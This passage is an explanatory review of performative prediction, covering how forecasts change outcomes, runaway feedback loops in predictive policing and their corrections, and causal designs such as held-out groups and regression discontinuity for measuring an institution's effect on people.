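Some researchers treat calibration as the basic test of an honest forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasters can always pass this test, even when their forecasts change the outcomes and even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. The method runs an algorithm that corrects its predictions after each new case, then picks at random among the prediction rules it produced. The guarantee can cover many subgroups at once, so that predictions match outcomes within each of them. The result assumes that predictions affect people's outcomes but not their features.

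This goes further than the 1954 result because it includes an efficient way to find the forecast. But Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the outcome's probability is always 0.01 closer to one half than the prediction is. A prediction of 0.30 makes the probability 0.31, and a prediction of 0.80 makes it 0.79. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.50 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst possible, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who always predicted 0, or always predicted 1, would have a squared error of 0.01.

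Perdomo also notes that data from a calibrated forecaster look as if the forecasts had no influence. The problem with the settled programmes is one case of this. A classifier can be well calibrated after deployment and still have a strong effect in either direction, so good calibration isn't evidence that the population is unaffected.

### Where real institutions differ from the model

The basic distribution map has no memory, so an institution that deploys the same model twice gets the same data distribution both times, whatever it did in between. This poorly describes many of the responses in the previous section. A taxpayer who stopped filing after an audit letter may not resume filing when the agency changes its selection rule, and a backlash can take years to appear.

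A short test can mislead an agency when the map has memory. Suppose each year's rate is halfway between last year's rate and the one the backfiring formula would give. The agency raises its prediction from 0.25 to 0.35 and keeps it there. The rate is 0.28 after one year, 0.295 after two, and approaches 0.31. If the agency stopped the test after the first year, it would find only half of the harm. Several researchers have extended the theory to maps with memory, and retraining still converges under suitable conditions. However, an institution would need a long series of records to estimate such a map.

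Real responses are often not smooth. Officials tend to act when a score crosses a cut-off, as doctors do when they treat patients above a certain risk, so the outcome jumps at that point. Suppose officers go to a district only if its predicted offending rate is at least 0.25, and that the actual rate is 0.10 with them and 0.40 without them. If the agency predicts 0.40, officers go and the rate falls to 0.10. The agency then predicts 0.10, officers stay away, and the rate returns to 0.40. No single prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0.10 and 0.40 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the smoothness restrictions "patently false in practice" for this reason.

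Their solution is to let the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data. In the cut-off example, the agency could predict 0.25 half the time and slightly less than 0.25 the other half. Officers would then go out half the time, the pooled rate would be 25%, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the pooled data. Farina and Perdomo proved that if the loss is convex, mixtures arbitrarily close to stable exist for every distribution map, however abruptly people respond. If the loss is not convex, as with most neural networks, even roughly stable mixtures may not exist.

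They also counted how many models an institution must deploy to find such a mixture, since deployment is often the slow and expensive part. Their procedure needs about *d* log(1/*δ*) deployments for a model with *d* parameters and a tolerance of *δ*, and they proved that no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. Earlier methods needed exponentially more deployments, but the new procedure still needs a lot for a public agency. Ignoring constants, a model with 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01 would take about 460 deployments, or 38 years of monthly updates.

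A stable mixture isn't necessarily a good policy. In the cut-off example, the agency could predict 0.25 every time. Officers would always go out, offending would stay at 10%, and the squared error would be 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the mixture. But the mixture sends officers at random, so comparing the two halves of the data shows that the rate is 10% with them and 40% without them.

#### Drift from outside

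In the basic framework, only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside changes. In each round, a share *α* of the data comes from a source that doesn't respond to the model but may drift independently, and the rest comes from the usual distribution map. This makes convergence easier. If half the data don't respond, a slope of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and predictions that would have diverged now converge. But the stable model can change from round to round, so retraining has to track it.

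Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit data on 30,000 people, whose reactions they simulated. A larger share of outside data helped retraining stay close to the stable model when the outside source stayed the same, but made retraining worse when the source changed at random.

The simulation used set values for *α* and the outside source, but an agency would not know them. Suppose the district agency raises its prediction from 0.25 to 0.35 and offending falls to 0.19. The preventive programme would produce this result, but so would the backfiring programme if an improving job market lowered the rate by 0.12 in the same year. As with the tax audits, the agency could tell the two apart only by comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise.

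#### From a pilot to everyone else

Institutions often try a model on a small group before using it more widely, and the people in the pilot may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) works out how far a model's error could rise in such cases. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite, so the model performs very well in the pilot but fails on release.

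Their limits grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change after deployment, so the more people an institution helps, the less its altered data can reveal about people it has not yet reached. They illustrate this with German employment records, imagining a job centre that uses a model to decide who gets training. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. If the centre retrained its model on the changed data, the model's error on the original population would, with 95% confidence, exceed its training error by at most 0.3 units of logistic loss. Of that, 0.01 allows for sampling error and 0.29 for people's responses.

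That is a weak guarantee, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a total loss of only 0.69. The researchers offer the case as an illustration and had no records of real predictions, so the 1,816 changes cannot be attributed to a model. More usefully, they point out that of the models an institution trains along the way, the one from before any feedback has the tightest guarantee. They still recommend keeping the later, altered samples, which help show how strongly people respond.

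#### Records and the choice of loss

The theory also assumes that the institution can measure its loss, but in practice the distribution map describes only the records. The formula 0.10 + 0.6*p* would fit a district where officers push people into crime. It would fit equally well if officers only recorded more of the crime that was already there, as in models of police patrols. An agency that varied its prediction and carefully measured the slope would get 0.6 in both cases.

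Even with perfect records, someone has to choose the loss function. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate so that staff can help them. The schools want those predictions to turn out wrong, so a loss that rewards accuracy would be the wrong choice.

### Is this a political question?

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that researchers on performative prediction treat the influence of predictions as a technical problem, when it is normal for any model that an institution acts on. A score that helps prosecutors prioritise cases affects, by design, which witnesses they interview and which evidence they analyse. They think institutions should respond with continuous engagement instead of looking for an equilibrium. They would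 judge a model by comparing its effects with what the organisation was doing before, and let the people with a stake in it choose the objective.

The mathematics supports much of this. Stability is a poor goal because the backfiring programme is stable even though it creates 150 offenders. Squared error is also a poor goal if it gives the same score to a district with an 80% offending rate and one with a 20% rate.

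The objection is weaker against the framework itself, which does not require any particular loss. As Perdomo points out, the loss can reward a desired outcome directly and ignore accuracy. If the district agency counts each offence as a loss of 1, the optimal prediction under the backfiring programme is still 0. Under the preventive programme it is about 0.67, which reduces offending to zero. That prediction is very inaccurate, with a squared error of 0.44, more than twice that of the stable prediction.

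An agency that ties the number of officers to its prediction could end up in the odd position of announcing a forecast of 67% in order to get an offending rate of zero. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention that banks could avoid this kind of problem by predicting the risk of default separately for each interest rate they might charge. The district agency could likewise predict the offending rate for each number of officers and then choose the number openly. Residents could then debate how much police attention they would accept for a given fall in crime, since no loss function can settle that question for them.

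They would need to know whether the officers' presence raises or lowers the rate before they could make progress on that argument. Asking residents won't reliably tell them, and neither will retraining while the prediction stays at 0.25.

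## Telling more crime from more records of crime

Police records are a poor guide to whether patrols raise or lower crime, because officers create some of the records themselves. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. In predictive policing, software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. More patrols discover more incidents, so the new records seem to confirm the forecast even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.

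### Two districts where crime never changes

Suppose a police force has 100 patrols to divide between two districts, North and South. A patrol discovers 0.6 incidents on average in North and 0.5 in South, and these rates never change. The force splits its patrols evenly in the first round, then divides them in each later round in proportion to the incidents it recorded in each district the round before.

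| Round | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Discovered in North | Discovered in South | Total discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 32.7 | 22.7 | 55.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 35.4 | 20.5 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 18.3 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 16.2 | 50.3 | 8.1 | 58.4 |
| 20 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 58.2 | 1.5 | 59.7 |

Matching patrols to crime would give North 54.5% of them (0.6 / 1.1). The force reaches that figure in round 2, because the patrols that produced the round 1 records were evenly split. From then on, North's records are higher both because its crime rate is higher and because it has more patrols. The ratio of North's patrols to South's grows by a factor of 1.2 every round, so North's share approaches 100%.

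Incidents per patrol are 0.6 in North and 0.5 in South in every row, but a police chief who saw only the incident counts would think crime had almost doubled in North and nearly vanished from South.

If both rates were 0.5, the split would never change. A force that began with 80% of its patrols in North, perhaps because of an old enforcement campaign, would keep finding 80% of its incidents there.

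### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues studied a similar process in which chance plays a part and old records never expire. They imagine one officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn in which red balls stand for North's records and black balls for South's. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer goes to North if it is red and to South if it is black.
2. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's crime rate.
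3. If the officer discovers one, add a ball of the same colour.

When the two crime rates are equal, North's long-run share of the balls follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black, the share will almost certainly end up within about 3 percentage points of its starting value of 62%. A police force with a short history therefore ends up with a split set by chance, while one with a long history stays close to its old split, and neither force learns that the rates are equal.

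When the rates differ, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with the higher rate, even if the rates are 11% and 10%. If North's current share is *x* and the crime rates are *λ*ₙ and *λ*ₛ, the chance that the next added ball is red is

*xλ*ₙ / (*xλ*ₙ + (1 − *x*)*λ*ₛ)

This is greater than *x* whenever North has the higher rate, so on average each new record pushes the share up.

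That result concerns the limit, which may be very far off. If two neighbourhoods have rates of 11% and 10% and start with equal records, then, ignoring chance, the busier one's records would have to grow about 86-fold before it received 60% of patrols, and about 31 billion-fold before it received 90%. Under the rule in the table, which uses only the latest round, it would reach 90% in about 23 rounds. Whether a runaway loop is a practical danger therefore depends heavily on how long a system keeps old records.

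Some predictive policing software can concentrate patrols in one district even when crime rates are equal across districts. For *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated patrols in districts with uniform crime. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a simple probabilistic rule preserved the imbalance in the historical records, while a machine-learning model sent all patrols to one district after 40 weeks.

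### Mixing in reports and correcting the records

Police receive crime reports from both neighbourhoods, wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues therefore added reported incidents to the urn, assuming that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, North's long-run share depends on how much weight the force gives to reported incidents and how much to those the officer discovers.

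| Weight on discovered incidents | Weight on reported incidents | North's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 56.8% |
| 0% | 100% | 54.5% (the correct share) |

Even a small weight on reports stops the runaway, but some of the error remains as long as discovered incidents count at all.

Ensign and colleagues propose removing the rest by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to each area's share of patrols. Reported incidents don't need this correction. Suppose 80 patrols go to North and discover 48 incidents, while 20 go to South and discover 10. The force discards 80% of the North records and 20% of the South ones, which leaves 9.6 and 8 on average. North then has 54.5% of the remaining records, which is the correct share. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a ball for that discovery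 only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The force could also keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 60 for North and 50 for South.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on drug-crime figures for Oakland, California, which Lum and Isaac (2016) had compiled for *To predict and serve?*. The area with the most records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, while the next had 379 and 2.82. Dividing patrols between the two in proportion to their estimated daily incidents would give the first area 56.7%. In 1,000-day simulations that used only discovered incidents, the urn model's allocation moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, and the correction brought that area's share back to about the right level.

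They also applied the correction to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software treats crimes like earthquakes, with each one raising the predicted risk of more nearby. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy. Because the correction changes only the input data, a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code.

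The correction recovers the rate at which officers discover crime, which may not be the rate at which crime occurs. If people deal drugs on the street in North and indoors in South, officers may discover more per patrol in North even if South has more dealing. The method also assumes that twice as many patrols discover twice as many incidents. If a second officer mostly sees what the first has seen, the correction will remove too much. It also can't help a district that gets no patrols, which has no records to reweight. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovery and reporting do not follow the true crime rate.

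### How much of the record do patrols supply?

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could estimate it without police data. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

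They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This run included no feedback, so the algorithm had reproduced an imbalance already in the records.

To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, and included the extra incidents in later forecasts. The gap between predicted rates for targeted and untargeted places grew wider than in the original run. They chose the 20% figure themselves, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in Oakland.

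Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) object in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that such scenarios are hypothetical. They point out that most systems that forecast where crime will happen rely on crimes the public reports, such as burglary, so any feedback loop would lead officers towards people who had called for help. PredPol says it does not use data on drug offences, traffic stops or arrests.

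Lum had already answered similar objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published a month after the Oakland study. She wrote that the Oakland data were crime reports and included incidents that led to no arrest. The feedback result also doesn't depend on an accurate map of drug use, because extra discoveries of crime would distort even a perfect set of records.

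Both sides have a point, and the size of the effect depends on the type of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%. If incidents discovered by police made up 6% of the records in the example, North would get 54.8% of patrols, almost exactly the right share. The share discovered by police could be far higher for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to report it. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), on a field trial in Pittsburgh, similarly distinguishes drug arrests from crimes with victims.

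### When victims supply the records

Forecasts that use only victims' reports avoid the feedback loop through patrols, but they can still be badly wrong if people in some districts report less. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this for Bogotá, Colombia. In an earlier survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

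The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's survey figures, then deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes. Each day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

The model with full information marked about the right number of squares as hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes marked only 20.4% as many as it should have in Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it marked 126.1%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be marked as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the cause was the data,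 not the particular algorithm.

Patrols have no effect in this simulation, so none of the error comes from feedback. The simulation undermines the urn model's assumption that reports track true crime. If victims reported 13% of crimes in North and 33% in South, a force that relied on reports alone would send North 32% of its patrols instead of 54.5%.

Akpinar and colleagues found that dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate, to correct for underreporting, gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The same multiplier applies to every square in a district. If five crimes occur in each of two squares, and victims report two in one square and none in the other, the second square's count stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

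The districts that lost out were not all poor. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest in Bogotá, and the researchers suggest that its low reporting rate may partly reflect the large share of thefts and burglaries there. An auditor who checked only whether patrols were concentrated in poor areas could miss such errors.

### Comparison with ordinary hot spots policing

Police forces concentrated patrols on high-crime areas long before they used machine learning, so the practical question is whether forecasts make the bias worse. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot spots policing in Baltimore. It simulated hot spots policing with density maps of past crimes, one version covering the last month and another a year or more.

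The researchers started from real crime records and simulated 300 days from January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Each day's forecast used only the crimes detected the day before and, in some runs, a random 40% of all crimes to represent public reports. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether public reports were included.

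PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes, averaged over the 300 days, in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by police share, and in six when measured by police share relative to crime.

But PredPol's patrols became more unequally distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer map. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, though the racial gap in police share usually changed fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the longer map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that ran a short pilot might therefore choose the method that would do worse later, although the simulation was too short to show whether PredPol's advantage in fairness would disappear.

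The bias did not grow steadily, and in some runs the racial gap narrowed for a time. Patrols in those runs had started by paying more attention to one group and were shifting towards the other. The gap could have widened again once the second group was getting more attention than the first.

The direction in which PredPol's method shifted patrols also depended on the data. It shifted them towards Black neighbourhoods when given only records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when given records of all crimes. With all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of recorded crime.

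These comparisons assume that police records include every crime and that the reporting rate is the same everywhere, which the Bogotá survey gives good reason to doubt. It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from feedback, because the real pattern of crime was changing too. None of the eight settings gave the models data on every crime regardless of where officers went, which would have helped separate the two causes.

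### What a simulation can establish

| Simulation | Effect of patrols on crime | Effect of patrols on records | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn model | None | Officers discover incidents at the true crime rate | None, or at the true crime rate |
| Oakland | None | 20% more recorded crime in targeted places | Whatever was in the police records |
| Bogotá | None | None | 13% to 33% of crimes, depending on the district |
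| Baltimore | None | Each officer detects a nearby crime with a 50% chance | None, or 40% of crimes everywhere |

In all four, patrols leave the amount of crime unchanged. This makes false growth in the records easy to see, but it rules out the deterrence that police departments hope for. Deterrence can also stop the runaway. Suppose that sending every patrol to one district would halve its crime, and that smaller deployments have proportionally smaller effects. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, North's share of patrols would then settle at about 64%, where a patrol discovers equally many incidents in either district. Determining which result applies to a real city requires evidence about deterrence, which a simulation can't provide if it assumes the answer.

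A simulation can refute a general claim by producing one plausible counterexample. The Bogotá results do this for the claim that removing arrests from the data makes forecasts unbiased. Simulations can also help researchers decide what to measure. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) ran a policing model under 105 combinations of assumptions. The average unfairness score rose from 0.7% to 21.5%, and the rate at which police learned of incidents outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in the results. A force worried about a feedback loop should therefore find out how much crime it misses in the places it rarely patrols.

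She and her colleagues call this "what-if" analysis and did not test it against real outcomes. Their results agree with the urn model, but this adds little independent support because they took some of their assumptions from that model.

### Checking the records against other evidence

To tell more crime from more records, a police force can compare discovered incidents with evidence that its patrols did not generate:

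1. Label each incident by how the police learned of it, keeping calls from the public separate from officers' own discoveries.
2. Divide the discovered incidents by the hours of patrol in each place.
3. Compare the trend with reported incidents from the same places and dates.
4. Compare both with a victim survey, which can also pick up crimes that nobody reported.

Suppose patrols in a district double and discovered incidents double too. The other two sources help to narrow down what happened.

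| Reported incidents | Crimes in the victim survey | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Officers are finding more of the crime that was already there |
| Up | Up | Crime has risen |
| Up | Unchanged | Victims are reporting more |
| Down | Up | Crime has risen, but victims are reporting less |
| Down | Down | Crime has fallen, although patrols are recording more of it |

Reports alone can't show whether crime has risen, because policing can also affect how often people report it. Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that people the police have stopped or questioned are less likely to report later crimes. A reform that builds trust may increase reports even if crime does not rise. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies for Bolivia, tracks victimisation and reporting separately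 for this reason. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for places whose records differ from those of similar places, but warns that the difference is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

Victim surveys are often too small to estimate a single district's reporting rate precisely. If the 10,000 people in the Bogotá survey were evenly spread across districts, about 526 lived in Usaquén. About 95 of them would have been victims, and about 12 of those victims would have told the police. With so few victims, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. These surveys also usually record where victims live, but patrols need to know where the crimes happened.

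Victim surveys are little help in measuring drug offences, so a police force would need something like the health survey that Lum and Isaac used. For serious assaults, it can use hospital admissions, since injured people usually seek treatment whether or not an officer was nearby.

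## Choosing a way to measure the effect on people

Even an agency with records it can trust, such as a good victim survey, still has to work out whether its own action caused the changes in them. Comparing the figures before and after the action fails when the agency acts where it expects trouble, as any agency that uses a classifier will.

Suppose 100 districts each average 20 burglaries a month, with ordinary chance variation. The agency sends extra patrols to the ten districts with the highest counts last month. Those ten will have averaged about 28 burglaries by chance, and next month they will average about 20 even if the patrols do nothing, a fall of nearly 30%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

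The error can also make a helpful action look harmful. If a classifier correctly forecasts that crime would rise from 100 incidents to 150 without action, and the action prevents 20 of them, the records show a rise from 100 to 130.

Comparing flagged people with everyone else is also a poor way to measure an intervention's effect. From 2012, Wisconsin scored middle school students on their risk of not finishing high school, so that schools could give extra help to those at high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, report that nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk students. That gap doesn't show that the help lowered graduation rates, because the high-risk students were already less likely to graduate.

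The designs below offer better comparisons, starting with the one that requires the fewest assumptions.

### Random held-out groups

A held-out group is the people an institution scores but deliberately does not act on. If it chooses them at random from the people it flagged, they differ from the rest only by chance. Suppose a tax office flags 2,000 returns that claim a tax credit and audits a random 1,000. A year later, 400 of the audited people claim the credit and 600 of the others do, so the audits reduced claims by about 20 percentage points. A recession or a change in the law would affect both groups, so it would not explain the difference.

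A held-out group also supplies retraining data that the action has not altered. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores and works out how large the group should be. A larger group gives a better updated score, but more patients go without score-guided care. The paper proves that the total harm to patients can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3) in a population of *N*, so a population 1,000 times as large can have only 100 times as much harm.

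A trial measures the effect of the action if the held-out people get no help, and the effect of the scores if staff choose which of them to help without seeing the scores. Measuring the effect of the scores may matter more in Wisconsin, because Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools could have picked an equally suitable group using only facts about the students' schools and districts.

Random assignment loses much of its value if people leave one group more than another. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gave 1,065 people a browser extension that left Google's AI summaries in place, hid them, or sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out, and others tried to get around the extension. The people who stayed were no longer a random sample, so Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

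A trial can also stop too early to measure the full effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Compared with a random control group, users who got the campaign spent 14.75% more time on late-night viewing and 2.18% more on the platform overall, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

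Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign that some users liked celebrity videos, then kept showing those users such videos. Random assignment shows that the campaign raised usage. The explanation is less certain, because it rests on patterns in what users later saw and watched. The platform could have tested this explanation by keeping the campaign data out of training for a random half of the users.

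### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of people reoffend within a year and an agency wants to detect a rise to 6%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A common rule of thumb, with *p* for the current rate and *d* for the difference, is:

people per group ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

This gives 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 7,600 people in each group. A fuller formula, which allows for the greater variation at 6%, gives about 8,150. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. If only half of the people in the treatment group receive the action, the difference shrinks to half a point and the agency needs about 30,000 per group.

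Agencies often have to treat whole neighbourhoods or schools at once. People in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. With clusters of *m* people and a correlation of *r*, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the agency needs about 15,000 people per group, in roughly 300 clusters. (With the fuller formula, it needs about 16,150.)

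Large clusters can make a trial much weaker than it looks. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial of dropout warning systems in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, or about 520 per school. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the trial found no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions. If the correlation between outcomes of students in the same school was 0.02, the effective sample size was about 11 times smaller than the actual one, equivalent to about 3,300 independent students. Many schools also struggled to implement the system, so the trial is weak evidence that help prompted by such warnings doesn't work.

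### Just above and just below a cut-off

Many institutions act on everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should closely resemble each other, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off probably comes from the action.

Suppose a probation service closely supervises everyone with a score of 70 or more. Below that cut-off, the reoffending rate rises by 1 percentage point per point of score and reaches 30% at a score of 69. Without supervision, 31% of people who score 70 should reoffend. If only 24% do, supervision reduced reoffending by 7 percentage points at the cut-off.

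The main assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. It fails if officers adjust scores to move people who worry them over the cut-off, or if another programme uses the same one. The result is also a local average effect, meaning the average effect on the people the design compares, so someone with a score of 95 might respond quite differently.

Perdomo and colleagues applied this design to Wisconsin's risk categories. They estimated that a high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. They had data on more than 200,000 students, but only those near a cut-off help much with the estimate. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Some students labelled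 high-risk may have received no extra help.

### An outside influence on the action

Sometimes an outside event makes the action more or less likely for reasons unrelated to the people concerned. Researchers call such an event an instrumental variable, or instrument. In the tax audits, for instance, the chance of an audit depended partly on how many returns arrived at the same time.

Suppose a tax office audits 30% of suspicious returns in quiet weeks and 20% in busy ones. A year later, 57% of the quiet-week filers claim the credit, compared with 60% of the busy-week filers. The quiet weeks had ten more audits and three fewer claims per 100 people, so each audit reduced the chance of a claim by 3/10, or 30 percentage points. This is also a local average effect, which applies to people whom the office would audit in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

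The analyst must assume that the week affects later claims only through the audits (the exclusion restriction) and that similar people file in both kinds of week. If quiet-week filers would have been 1 point less likely to claim anyway, the true effect is 20 points, not 30.

Such errors are much larger when the instrument is weak, meaning that it barely changes the chance of the action. If quiet weeks raised the audit rate by only 1 point, the same 1-point difference between filers would shift the estimate by 100 points. A weak instrument magnifies random variation in the same way. More data reduces random variation but doesn't fix a breach of the exclusion restriction, which the analyst has to judge from knowledge of the setting. The study that uses wind as an instrument for drone strikes in Pakistan depends on such a judgement.

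### Comparisons over time

When an institution introduces a programme in stages, places that have not started yet can serve as a comparison. Suppose one city starts in January and another starts a year later. During that year, crime falls from 100 to 80 in the first city and from 100 to 90 in the second. The estimated effect is a reduction of 10. This assumes that crime would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the programme, which is unlikely if the first city started early because of a sudden crime wave.

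Even with a sensible order, another event can affect one group at the same time. Agarwal and Sen discuss a study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), who compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages when Google introduced its AI summaries in the US. That comparison can't rule out something else that affected English readers in the same period.

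Places that started earlier make a poor comparison if the programme's effect grows over time. Suppose the programme prevents 10 crimes in a city's first year and 20 in its second. If a second city joins a year after the first, its crime falls by 10, but crime in the first city falls by a further 10. An analyst who used the first city as the comparison would find no effect.

An event study tracks outcomes in the days or weeks around each action. If a district averages two attacks a week before a raid and three a week after it, the estimated effect is one extra attack a week. This assumes that the timing of the raid was unrelated to what was about to happen, but officials often raid a place because an informant has warned of an attack. A flat trend before the raid does little to rule this out, because the warning may have come before the number of attacks changed. Event studies are more convincing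 when bad weather or a broken vehicle determined the date.

### When the comparison group is affected too

Most of these designs assume that acting on one person or place does not change outcomes for the comparison group. Such effects on the comparison group are called spillovers and can bias a result in either direction.

Suppose two neighbouring districts would each have 100 crimes without patrols, and patrols in one push 20 crimes into the other. The counts are then 80 and 120, so comparing the districts suggests a reduction of 40, although the total hasn't changed. If news of the patrols instead deters offenders in both districts, the counts might be 80 and 90. The comparison then suggests a reduction of 10, but the patrols prevented 30 crimes.

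An agency can reduce spillovers between the groups it compares by randomising whole towns that are far apart, but it will need a larger sample. It can also measure spillovers directly by acting on, say, 20% of flagged people in some towns and 80% in others, then comparing the people it left alone in the two groups of towns. If they do worse in the 80% towns, the action is probably hurting people who didn't receive it, perhaps through their friends or relatives.

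Digital platforms have an additional problem when one model serves all users. The model learns from users in the treatment group, which may change what it shows the control group.

### What a model's own logs can reveal

Institutions already store large amounts of data about past decisions. Whether those logs can reveal the effect of the predictions depends on how the institution made them, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain. They want to estimate

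E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)]

which is the average outcome *Y* for people with features *x* if someone set their prediction to *ŷ*.

Suppose a borrower's true chance of default is 0.2*x* + 0.5*ŷ*, where *x* is a measure of debt between 0 and 1 and *ŷ* is the risk predicted by the bank's model. The prediction has an effect because a higher predicted risk brings a higher interest rate. If the model always predicts *ŷ* = *x*, the default rate in the bank's logs will be 0.7*x*. The rate would be the same if only debt mattered (0.7*x*) or only the prediction did (0.7*ŷ*). Because *x* and *ŷ* are always equal, more data from this model can't separate their effects.

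Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the logs are more useful:

- The predictions contain some randomness. If the bank randomly adds or subtracts 0.1, the default rate moves by 0.05 in the same direction, which reveals the 0.5.
- The model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the bank predicts *ŷ* = *x*², the default rate is 0.2*x* + 0.5*x*². The curved part must come from the predictions, provided that debt itself has a straight-line effect.
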